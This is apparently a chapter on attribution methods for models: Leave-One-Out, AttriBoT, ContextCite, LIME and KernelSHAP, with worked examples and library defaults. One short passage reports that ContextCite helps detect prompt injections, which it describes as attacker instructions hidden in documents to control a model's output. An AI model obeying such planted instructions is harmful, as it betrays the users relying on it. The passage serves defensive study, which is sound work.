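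Yuan and colleagues then tested masking only one copy of the evidence. They gave four models six pages that contained the marked evidence and at least one copy of it, and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without masking. When they covered only the marked evidence, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy. For 41% to 56% of the answers, removing one region would have made the evidence look unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, but the effect was large in all four.

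Masking one region shows whether that region is necessary, and masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but neither result shows which copy the model used.

The second copy can also be in the model itself. If the model already learned an answer in training, removing a software manual passage that supports it changes little. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) ranked passages by importance twice, once using a base model and once using the same model after further training on the relevant material. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.36 for a fast version of Leave-One-Out and between 0.36 and 0.43 for three other attribution methods.

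Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should get credit whether or not the model already knew its content. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, arguing that crediting repeated passages falsely suggests that several independent sources supported the answer. If two people give a walker the same directions, for example, Sengupta and colleagues would credit the first person and give the second almost no credit.

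However, their own formula gives the first person no more credit than the second, just as A gets no more than B. It measures how much information each passage adds to what the others already provide, and they prove that two exact duplicates both get zero.

Someone who wants to shorten a prompt by one passage can rely on a score of zero, but deleting every passage that scored zero is unsafe because it could remove all copies of a fact. In the three-group example, it would delete both alarming findings.

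### AttriBoT: faster Leave-One-Out for language models

People often give a language model a set of documents along with a question, and want to know which passages influenced the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, used Leave-One-Out for this. They divide the context C into sources, such as sentences or paragraphs, and use the log-likelihood of the model's original response R to the question Q as the score. The attribution of source sᵢ is then:

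φᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

M + 1 calls can take a lot of compute when a 70-billion-parameter model has to process a long context each time. A longer context requires more calls and makes each call longer, so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. AttriBoT combines four ways to reduce this work.

The first is key-value caching. Most language models process text from left to right, and at each layer they compute two vectors for every token, called its key and its value. These depend only on the token and what comes before it. If we remove the seventh of ten sentences, the keys and values for the first six stay the same, so the model can reuse them and process only the last three. Over all ten removals, the model processes 45 sentences instead of 90. In theory this halves the computation, though Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.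 The attributions stay the same apart from small rounding differences.

Hierarchical attribution first scores whole paragraphs by removing them one at a time. It then joins the few highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter context and removes one sentence at a time from it. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

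That correlation suggests that redundancy within paragraphs was uncommon in this data. Under the "or" rule, if A and B were two sentences in the same paragraph, the paragraph would score 0.7 but the sentences' scores would add up to 0. If they were in different paragraphs, both paragraphs would score 0, and the method might discard them before examining any sentences.

A third option is to compute the attributions with a smaller *proxy model*. The large model writes the response, and the proxy only measures how likely that response is with and without each source. On HotpotQA, attributions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and attributions from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse.

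A proxy needs only the text of the response, so people can also use one when a hosted model does not reveal its probabilities. They then have no direct way to check that the two models rely on the same passages. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It compared five pairings of an AI agent's model with a proxy, and the proxies that best reproduced the agent's actions did not consistently give the best attributions. But the comparison judged attributions by whether they found the sources that annotators had marked, and a proxy can find those sources without showing which ones the original model used.

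Finally, *proxy pruning* uses the small model to discard unimportant sources and the large model to score the rest. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten sources included 85% of those that most affected the large model's output.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for each technique's theoretical speedup. The last column of the table shows the speedups calculated from these formulas for a context of 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs and a model with 70 billion parameters.

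| Technique | Approximate speedup for long contexts | Speedup in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value caching | 2 | 2 |
| Hierarchical attribution, keeping two paragraphs | Number of sentences per paragraph | 7.7 |
| Proxy model with 8 billion parameters | Size of the large model divided by size of the proxy | 8.8 |
| Proxy pruning, keeping ten sentences | Size of the large model divided by size of the proxy | 8.1 |

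The fastest combinations of these techniques were more than 300 times faster than plain Leave-One-Out, computing the attributions in about one-thirtieth of the time it takes to generate the response.

### Estimating every removal at once

AttriBoT reduces the compute per model call or the number of calls, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on its errors. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that such a guarantee is possible under an assumption about the model. Their method uses adjustable weights to reduce tokens' influence instead of deleting them. A weight of 0 leaves a token unchanged, 1 removes it from the model's attention calculations, and values in between weaken its influence.

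The gradient at the full prompt measures how the score changes when each token is weakened slightly, and one backward pass computes it for all tokens. Extrapolating from this to full removal can be inaccurate, because the score may not change linearly as a token is weakened further. The method therefore estimates the curvature and higher-order terms by giving all tokens random weights and measuring how the gradient changes.

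The assumption, called stability, is that these higher-order terms shrink quickly. If it holds, the number of calls depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the prompt. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1 billion parameters and a prompt of 12 short paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. The estimated terms shrank over the first four orders, as the assumption requires. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 paragraphs directly might have been faster. The method also requires the model's gradients, so it does not work when only the model's outputs are available.

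### What AttriBoT's tests measure

Liu and colleagues evaluated AttriBoT on about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They computed exact Leave-One-Out scores with the large model and used a statistical test to pick out the sources with unusually high scores. They then graded each faster method by how highly it ranked those sources.

The alternatives included attention weights, gradients, the similarity in meaning between each source and the response, and ContextCite, which fits a linear model to randomly masked contexts. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, AttriBoT offered the best trade-off between agreement and computing time on all three datasets. It matched ContextCite's agreement with several orders of magnitude less computing time. In a repeat of the test with a large Qwen model, only attention weights remained competitive with AttriBoT.

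This is good evidence that AttriBoT approximates Leave-One-Out well, but it cannot show that Leave-One-Out is the right target. In the three-group example, a perfect approximation would still give A and B zero, and a method that credited them would score worse because it disagreed with Leave-One-Out. Liu and colleagues recognise the problem with redundancy and strongly recommend first removing duplicated text from the context. That helps with repeated passages, but not with different findings that support the same conclusion, such as chest pain and low blood pressure.

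The AttriBoT paper also compared the attributions with sentences people had marked as important in HotpotQA. A version of AttriBoT that was 300 times faster than exact Leave-One-Out scored only 10% lower on this test. The test doesn't use Leave-One-Out as the standard, but it measures plausibility, since the model may not have used the sentences people marked. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined more directly whether a model used a passage, and reported that Leave-One-Out was only somewhat better than chance at telling whether a claim came from it.

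A method trained to imitate Leave-One-Out can find marked evidence better than Leave-One-Out itself. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) computed Leave-One-Out scores for decision models on a large set of training questions, then fitted a linear formula that predicts these scores from the model's attention to each part of the document. After training, the formula needs no masked inputs and runs 33 to 36 times faster than Leave-One-Out.

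On 3,279 new questions, the formula's top choice matched human-marked evidence more often than Leave-One-Out's did for 20 of the 24 models tested. The two methods performed about equally when removing a single passage could change the prediction substantially. The formula did better when the document repeated the evidence or the model could answer without it. A likely reason is that a model still attends to a passage when another passage contains the same fact. Cheng and colleagues were looking for evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model, so their result does not show that the formula describes the model's behaviour more faithfully.

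## Fitting a weighted linear model to masked inputs with LIME

Leave-One-Out never removes two groups together, so in the three-group example it gives no credit to the chest pain or the low blood pressure. LIME removes random combinations of groups and fits the additive formula g(z) to the model's scores. The formula is a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the value function, and it only has to be accurate near the input being explained.

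### The 2016 algorithm

The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues published has five steps:

1. Draw N random masks. For each one, choose at random how many groups to keep, and then which ones.
2. Build the masked inputs, run the model on them and record each score v(z).
3. Give each mask the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and the full one.
4. Use the lasso to select K groups.
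5. Fit the additive formula again by weighted least squares, with only those K groups.

The rule in step 3 is the *proximity kernel*. The full input gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls as a mask removes more. The kernel width σ controls how quickly it falls. For text, D is usually the cosine distance between the mask and a list of M ones, which equals 1 − √(k/M) when the mask keeps k of the M groups. A mask that keeps half the words is at a distance of about 0.29, however long the text is.

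The lasso is a regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients, which sets weak ones to exactly zero. LIME relaxes the penalty until K groups have non-zero coefficients. Because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients of those K groups, step 5 estimates them again without it, by choosing the values that minimise

Σ π(z) × (v(z) − g(z))²

over the sampled masks. K keeps the explanation short enough to read, and Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used 10. A group that is missing from the result may still have an effect, just not one large enough to be selected.

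### Results on the three-group example

The example has only eight masks, so we can use each of them once instead of sampling, and keep all three groups in the formula. With cosine distance, no penalty and σ = 0.25, the best fit is

g = 0.661 + 0.076 (if A is present) + 0.076 (if B is present) + 0.113 (if C is present)

| Groups kept | Distance | Weight | Model's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
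| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| A, B | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| A, C or B, C | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| A or B alone | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| C alone | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| none | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

C still ranks first, as it did with Leave-One-Out, but A and B now get a little credit. They don't get more because the score collapses only when both are missing, and the only two masks that remove both have weights of 0.06 and almost zero. The fit is far off on these two masks and reasonably close on the rest.

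C's attribution is also slightly wrong, because C adds exactly 0.1 to every combination of the other groups but LIME gives it 0.113. The additive formula has no term for the overlap between A and B, and when the weights are unequal, part of the resulting error goes into C's coefficient. If the model instead requires both alarming findings, the same calculation gives 0.62 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.087 for C.

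Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled masks and showing the result to the user. The official library returns R², the share of the weighted variation in the scores that the fit accounts for. In this example R² is only 0.26, so the three numbers leave out most of what the model does.

### How the kernel width changes the answer

Repeating the calculation with other widths gives quite different attributions for the same model and the same note:

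| Kernel width σ | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Very large | 0.350 | 0.100 |

The first row matches Leave-One-Out. As the kernel narrows, masks that remove two or more groups get negligible weight compared with masks that remove only one. The fit then depends only on the full input and the M masks that remove one group, so its coefficients are the Leave-One-Out attributions.

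This limit holds only if the fit has no penalty. With a penalty, a very narrow kernel leaves so little weight on any mask except the full input that the penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes a related failure with sampled data, where the surrogate becomes a constant and misses all the relevant information if only samples almost identical to the input carry any weight.

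With a very wide kernel, every mask counts equally. Each group is present in half of the eight masks, whichever other groups are present, so its coefficient is the average score with the group minus the average score without it. For A, this is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. In game theory this is called the *Banzhaf value*, the unweighted average of the changes in score from adding a group to each mask of the other groups. A adds 0.7 in the two masks without B and nothing in the two masks with B, so its average is again 0.35.

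Here the Banzhaf values add up to 0.8, the full rise in the score, but only because no more than two groups interact. If any one of five findings were enough to produce the 0.7, each would make a difference only when the other four were absent, which happens in one mask out of 16. Each would get 0.044, and together they would account for less than a third of the 0.7.

LIME therefore measures the effect of removing a little of the input when the kernel is narrow, and what each group contributes with half of the input missing on average when the kernel is wide. At widths in between, the attributions don't have such a simple meaning, and C's attribution can fall below both its narrow-kernel and wide-kernel limits.

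### What current libraries do by default

The official Python library, LIME, departs from the 2016 procedure. According to its documentation, it fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to zero, though the lasso is available as an option. If the user asks for six groups or fewer, the library adds them to the formula one at a time. Otherwise, it fits a model to all the groups and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

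The library's kernel also differs from the 2016 formula. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that the library multiplies cosine distances by 100, so its default width of 25 for text corresponds to 0.25. But the library's exponent is −D²/(2 × 0.25²), which is equivalent to using σ ≈ 0.35 in the 2016 formula, so two people who both report a kernel width of 0.25 may have used different kernels. In the three-group example, the wider kernel changes the attributions to 0.16 for A and B and 0.09 for C, so C drops from first place to last.

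The way the library samples masks also affects the result. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, it picks uniformly at random how many words to remove, from 1 to M. With three groups, a third of the samples are empty, and the full text appears only once among the default 5,000. A mask that the library draws more often counts more in the fit, whatever its kernel weight. If we include these frequencies in the example, A and B get about 0.29 each and C gets 0.22.

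Other libraries implement the method differently. The table compares the official LIME library with Captum (for PyTorch models), Interpreto (for language models) and Xplique (for TensorFlow models).

| Library | Regression | Samples | Distance | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text | Ridge | 5,000 | Cosine | 25, on distances multiplied by 100 |
| LIME, images | Ridge | 1,000 | Cosine | 0.25 |
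| LIME, tables | Ridge | 5,000 | Euclidean | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Captum | Lasso, penalty 0.01 | 25 | Cosine | 1 |
| Interpreto | Linear | 100 | Cosine | Set by a function |
| Xplique | Ridge, penalty 2 | 150 | Euclidean | 45 |

Captum's defaults come close to the Banzhaf value. Captum keeps each group with a probability of one half, so all masks are equally likely, and replaces removed values with zero. With a width of 1, every mask then gets a weight of at least 0.61. However, when all masks count equally, the lasso penalty of 0.01 shrinks each coefficient by about 0.04 and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. This matters little for log-odds but a lot for probabilities, where C's 0.10 would fall to 0.06. Captum's 25 samples are also too few to estimate more than about 25 coefficients without relying on the penalty.

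### LIME for tables

For tables, the official library draws new column values at random instead of using a fixed reference value. By default, it first divides each numerical column into four ranges that hold equal numbers of training rows. It then generates new rows by drawing a value for every column from a bell curve centred on the column's average, or on the input's value if the user chooses that option. The library works out each row's mask after generating the row, putting a one for each column whose new value falls in the same range as the original.

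For a patient with a heart rate of 100, the coefficient therefore compares scores for heart rates in the same quarter of the data with scores for all other heart rates. A group that the mask "keeps" may still have changed within its range. If a model gives high risk scores to patients with very slow or very fast heart rates, the slow ones raise the average score outside the top range, so a fast heart rate looks less important than it is.

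The R version of the library has a different default again. Its manual on CRAN, the main R package archive, lists 5,000 samples and the Gower distance, which is designed for tables that mix numbers and categories.

### Early tests on models with known features

To test whether LIME identifies the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models simple enough to inspect. They used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, and trained logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any review. They then used LIME to pick ten words for each prediction and counted how many of the words the model relied on were among them. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of these words for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

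"Why Should I Trust You?" compares LIME with a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. Leave-One-Out has the same difficulty with A and B.

A second test used the sizes of the coefficients as well. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy and checked whether the model's prediction changed when they removed those words. A simulated user tried to predict this from the explanation alone. Across four kinds of model, LIME's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was between 92% and 97%, compared with 45% to 58% for the greedy method.

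These results made a good case for LIME in 2016. But the first test covered only small models that used a few words at a time, and it did not check whether LIME gave those words the right amounts of credit.

### What the coefficients converge to

With enough samples, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values, which several papers have derived. Garreau and von Luxburg started with linear models on tabular data and proved that each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that column, so LIME picks out columns that matter. However, the constant of proportionality depends on the kernel width and can be zero, in which case an important column disappears from the explanation.

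Suppose a model's score rises linearly with heart rate, and a patient's heart rate is 0.6 standard deviations above average. LIME puts this patient in the range from 0 to 0.67 standard deviations above average. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, the coefficient is the slope times the weighted average heart rate of samples inside this range minus the weighted average outside it. The weighted samples form a bell curve centred somewhere between the average patient and this one. At a kernel width of about 0.88 standard deviations, the curve is centred on the middle of the range, so the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. At smaller widths the coefficient is negative, even though a higher heart rate always raises the score.

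Their version weights samples by true distance, whereas the library only checks which columns have left their original range, so this exact error would not occur in the library. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same authors, analysed the default weights and models that need not be linear. The explanations again settled on fixed values, and columns that the model didn't use had no influence on them. The paper recommends using as many samples as possible.

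Mardaoui and Garreau did a similar analysis for text and found that LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide a simple decision tree's output. They also proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of the individual models. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its LIME explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

Changing the width can reverse a coefficient's sign for text as well. In one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Their guarantee that the coefficients converge is also of little practical use for choosing N, because the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words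 and, at the default width, includes a factor of more than 10⁶⁹. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the theory can't be used to work out how many.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) connects LIME to integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. For image classifiers whose output changes smoothly, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels. LIME therefore approximates the gradient method's result for these models without access to their weights.

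### Differences between runs and attempts to fix them

Two runs of LIME on the same input draw different masks, so they can give different attributions. If the model is deterministic and exactly additive, any sufficiently varied set of masks gives the same unpenalised fit. The variation between runs comes from behaviour that the formula can't express.

In the three-group example, the equal-weight fit is off by 0.175 on every mask's score, and the attributions depend on which of these errors the sample includes most often. With 25 random masks, C's attribution of 0.10 has a standard deviation of about 0.07 between runs, which falls to 0.005 with 5,000 masks. Halving the standard deviation requires four times as many masks.

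The proposed repairs address different causes:

- S-LIME uses a statistical test while it selects groups and draws more masks if another run might select a different group.
- OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that gives the most stable results while keeping the fit above a level that the user sets.
- LINEX fits surrogates to several neighbourhoods of the input together and suppresses features whose effects change sign from one neighbourhood to another.
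- *GLIME* (2023) builds the proximity weights into the sampling, so that nearby masks come up more often and all samples count equally. This avoids spending most model calls on masks with very small weights.

There are many more variants. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys them, including versions for graphs, time series and survival models.

Stability is useful, but it doesn't make an attribution correct. Using all eight masks in the example removes the randomness, yet A's attribution can still be anything from 0 to 0.35, depending on the width. More samples make the attribution for a given width more precise, but they don't show which width to use. OptiLIME chooses a width by looking for repeatable results, but the most repeatable width may not suit the user's question.

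### How the sampler changes the explanation

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested how much LIME's explanations depend on how it generates samples. The model was a random forest that predicted income from six columns of US census data, and Burger explained its predictions for 250 people. He kept LIME's weighting and ridge regression but replaced its sampler with several alternatives.

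The reference method, joint sampling, copied complete records from the 150 most similar people in the training data, so every combination of values was real. Repeating this procedure measured random variation. Another version shuffled each column separately, which kept each value realistic but broke the links between columns. An anomaly detector then flagged samples that did not resemble real records. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs on the 50 most similar people in a separate test set.

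| Sampler | Samples flagged as unusual | Top feature differs from the reference | Error on similar real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sampling (reference) | 4.2% | – | 0.0064 |
| Joint sampling, repeated | 4.2% | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| All columns shuffled | 4.8% | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 35.9% | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

The detector flagged 10.1% of real test records as unusual, and about three and a half times that share of LIME's samples. LIME's explanations had a different top feature from the reference in nine cases out of ten, and its surrogate also predicted the model's outputs for similar people less accurately.

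LIME's sampler drew values from the whole training set instead of the 150 nearest records, and it ignored links between columns. These results don't establish which was responsible, but shuffling the columns had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the wider region mattered more than the broken links. The error measure also favours joint sampling, because both use real people close to the one in question. Someone who wants to know how the model would respond to unusual inputs might reasonably prefer LIME's broader samples.

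The shuffled version may be more worrying, because it changed the top feature in a fifth of cases but barely changed the error. Two surrogates can therefore fit the model equally well but give different top features, so a good fit is not enough to establish the ranking.

A surrogate can also fit well on average but poorly close to the input. In a separate experiment with a small neural network and two features, Burger fitted logistic surrogates, which are linear in the log-odds, around 50 points where the network was undecided. The squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the samples were in that inner region, so they had little effect on the average.

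### ContextCite: the same idea for a language model's context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, applied LIME's approach to the problem that AttriBoT addresses, finding the parts of a context that influenced a language model's response. The feature groups are usually sentences. The method has four steps:

1. Keep or delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and repeat this to produce a set of random ablations (masked contexts).
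2. For each ablation, calculate the probability p that the model would give its original response.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds.
4. Fit the additive formula with the lasso and use its coefficients as the attributions.

For long responses, p is so small that its log-odds nearly equal ln p, the log-likelihood that AttriBoT uses. ContextCite can also explain a single statement in the response, and it can reuse the same ablations for every statement.

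ContextCite has no proximity kernel, so it weights all ablations equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel. Apart from the lasso's shrinkage, ContextCite approximates the Banzhaf value on the log-odds scale. If A, B and C were three sentences of a context, the fit without the lasso penalty would give 1.79 to A, 1.79 to B and 0.81 to C. Leave-One-Out on the same scale gives 0, 0 and 0.81.

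A context may contain hundreds of sentences, but a statement usually depends on only a few. Cohen-Wang and colleagues confirmed this by deleting sentences one at a time and counting those that changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Because so few sentences matter, the number of ablations the lasso needs grows, in theory, with k × log(d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. Going from 100 to 1,000 sentences requires only about 50% more ablations if k stays the same.

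They then measured how the surrogate's error on new ablations changed with the number of ablations used to fit it, for news summaries and for questions about Wikipedia articles. The lasso was accurate after only a few ablations. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer ablations than sentences. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or outperformed Leave-One-Out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and using up to 256 could improve it further.

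The researchers compared the methods by removing the one, three or five sentences each method ranked highest and measuring how far the response's log-probability fell. By definition, no method can beat Leave-One-Out when only one sentence is removed, but that isn't guaranteed for three or five.

ContextCite can also help detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. It ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. In most of the failures that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe, the attack had only partly worked or had changed the response subtly.

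Like Leave-One-Out, ContextCite has trouble when many sentences contain the same information, and it can miss the evidence for a statement that follows from an earlier part of the response. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of another, for example by making "he" refer to a different person. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest relying on the attributions only after checking that they predict the effects of a few held-out ablations.

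## Computing Shapley values by weighted regression with KernelSHAP

LIME's attributions depend on a kernel width, and there is no known principled way to choose it. KernelSHAP also uses weighted regression but has no kernel width to set, because its mask weights are derived by requiring the regression's coefficients to be Shapley values.

### The Shapley value

Suppose we start with the empty note and restore its groups one at a time, crediting each group with the change in score when it arrives. The change can depend on which groups are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. With three groups there are six orders:

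| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

Whichever alarming finding is added first is credited with the whole 0.7, and each is added before the other in half of the orders. The values in every row add up to 0.8, the full rise in the score, so the averages also add up to 0.8.

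Ten groups have more than 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 masks. A group's contribution depends on which groups came before it and not on their order, so we can average over masks instead:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × (v(z with i) − v(z))

The sum runs over the masks z that remove group i, and s is the number of groups that z keeps. The factor in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly those s groups come before i. When i is A, this factor is 1/3 for the empty mask, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. Adding A raises the output by 0.7 for the empty mask and for C alone, and doesn't change it for the other two, so A's Shapley value is 0.7/3 + 0.7/6 = 0.35.

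If the model needs both alarming findings instead of either one, A adds 0.7 only when it comes after B. That also happens in half of the orders, so the attributions are again 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1.

### The properties behind the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's score on the full input. If φ₀ is the score of the fully masked input, this is the same as efficiency.
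- *Missingness*: a group that is already missing from the input gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a group contributes at least as much as before, whichever other groups are present, the group's attribution does not fall.

Leave-One-Out is consistent but not locally accurate. LIME has neither property. With a width of 0.25, its formula gives the full note 0.93 instead of the model's 0.9. Consistency implies that a group with the same contributions in two models must get the same attribution in both. Adding C to any mask raises the output by 0.1 whether the model requires either alarming finding or both, but LIME gives C 0.113 in the first case and 0.087 in the second.

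The 2017 paper states that Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties. This claim relies on a theorem that the game theorist Peyton Young proved in 1985, which also requires *symmetry*, meaning that two groups with the same effect in every mask must get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee wrongly believed that consistency implied symmetry. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that also works here. If we always restore the groups in the order A, B, C, the attributions are 0.7, 0 and 0.1. They have all three properties but violate symmetry between A and B.

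Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, repaired the theorem by adding symmetry for the groups present in the input. He also found that the Shapley formula printed in the 2017 paper uses the wrong weights. In one of his examples, the formula's attributions add up to 1 although the score rises by 2. KernelSHAP does not use that formula, so the mistake does not affect its results.

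Lloyd Shapley's original theorem used *additivity* in place of consistency. Additivity requires that if a score is the sum of two other scores, each group's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question this requirement in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Without it, we could divide the 0.8 equally among A, B and C and still satisfy efficiency and symmetry, and give zero to any group without an effect. Additivity is natural for a random forest, but harder to justify for a model that is not a sum of simpler ones.

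### The Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP fits the same additive formula as LIME, by weighted least squares and without a penalty. A mask that keeps s of the M groups gets the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of masks that keep s groups. With ten groups, a mask that keeps one group or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014, which is 70 times smaller. There are more masks of the second kind, 252 compared with 10, but even together they have only 36% of the weight of the masks that keep one group.

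LIME's kernel gives more weight to masks that keep most of the input. The Shapley kernel weights masks that remove most of the input as heavily as masks that keep most of it, because a group of features is as likely to come first in a random ordering as last. KernelSHAP's attributions therefore depend heavily on the model's output when almost all of the original input is removed.

For the empty mask and the full one, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. Even a tiny error on either mask would then outweigh everything else, so the fit has to match both exactly. This gives two constraints:

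φ₀ = v(no groups)

φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ = v(all groups)

A program can use the two constraints that the infinite weights impose to eliminate two of the unknowns before it solves the regression. It can instead replace these weights with a large number, such as the million that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) proves that a very large weight also leads to the Shapley values.

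Charnes and colleagues published an equivalent constrained minimisation in a 1988 book on econometrics. Lundberg and Lee discovered the parallel while preparing their paper and credited the earlier work in a footnote.

### Results on the three-group example

With three groups, the kernel gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the six masks between the empty note and the full one. Because these weights are equal, the problem is ordinary least squares with two constraints.

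The first constraint sets φ₀ to 0.1. Without the second constraint, the best fit to the six masks is 0.49 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.24 for C. These add up to 1.22, which is 0.42 more than the 0.8 that the second constraint requires. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) gives a closed-form solution to the constrained problem that removes this excess. Each group appears in as many masks as any other group, and each pair in as many as any other pair, so the solution subtracts the same amount, 0.14, from each group's value. The results are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.1, which are the Shapley values from the table of orders.

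| Groups kept | Model's score | Fitted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| B, C | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

We can confirm that this is the best fit from the residuals (the model's scores minus the fitted ones). Three of the six inner masks keep A, and their residuals are 0.35, 0 and 0.35, which add up to 0.7. The totals for B and C are also 0.7. The attributions must sum to 0.8, so we can only change them by moving credit from one group to another. Moving a little credit from C to A would reduce the errors on masks that keep A without C, but increase those on masks that keep C without A by just as much. Because the totals are equal, no small move improves the fit, and a least-squares problem like this one has only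 one minimum.

However, the fitted formula approximates the model poorly. It is off by 0.35 on four of the six inner masks, which is half the size of the effect that A and B share. The equal-weight fit that LIME approaches with a very wide kernel has the same three attributions, but its φ₀ is 0.275 instead of 0.1, and it is off by 0.175 on all eight masks. KernelSHAP's total squared error is 0.49, twice the equal-weight fit's 0.245, because of the efficiency constraint that makes its attributions add up correctly.

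Shapley values and an equal-weight fit give A, B and C the same attributions only because no more than two groups interact. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 if at least one of three cues is present. Each cue comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding a cue raises the score only when the other two are absent, which is one of their four possible masks, so the equal-weight fit gives each cue 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the rise unassigned. The results differ because the Shapley value weights arriving first, second and third equally, while the equal-weight fit gives half the weight to arriving second, since two of the four masks contain exactly one of the other cues.

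### Why the regression returns Shapley values

The balance of residuals also explains why the method works for any number of groups. At the best fit, the weighted total of the residuals over the inner masks that keep a group must be the same for every group. Multiplying all the weights by one constant doesn't change the best fit, so we can use the simpler weight 1/C(M − 2, s − 1). *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) shows in a short calculation that the two weights are proportional.

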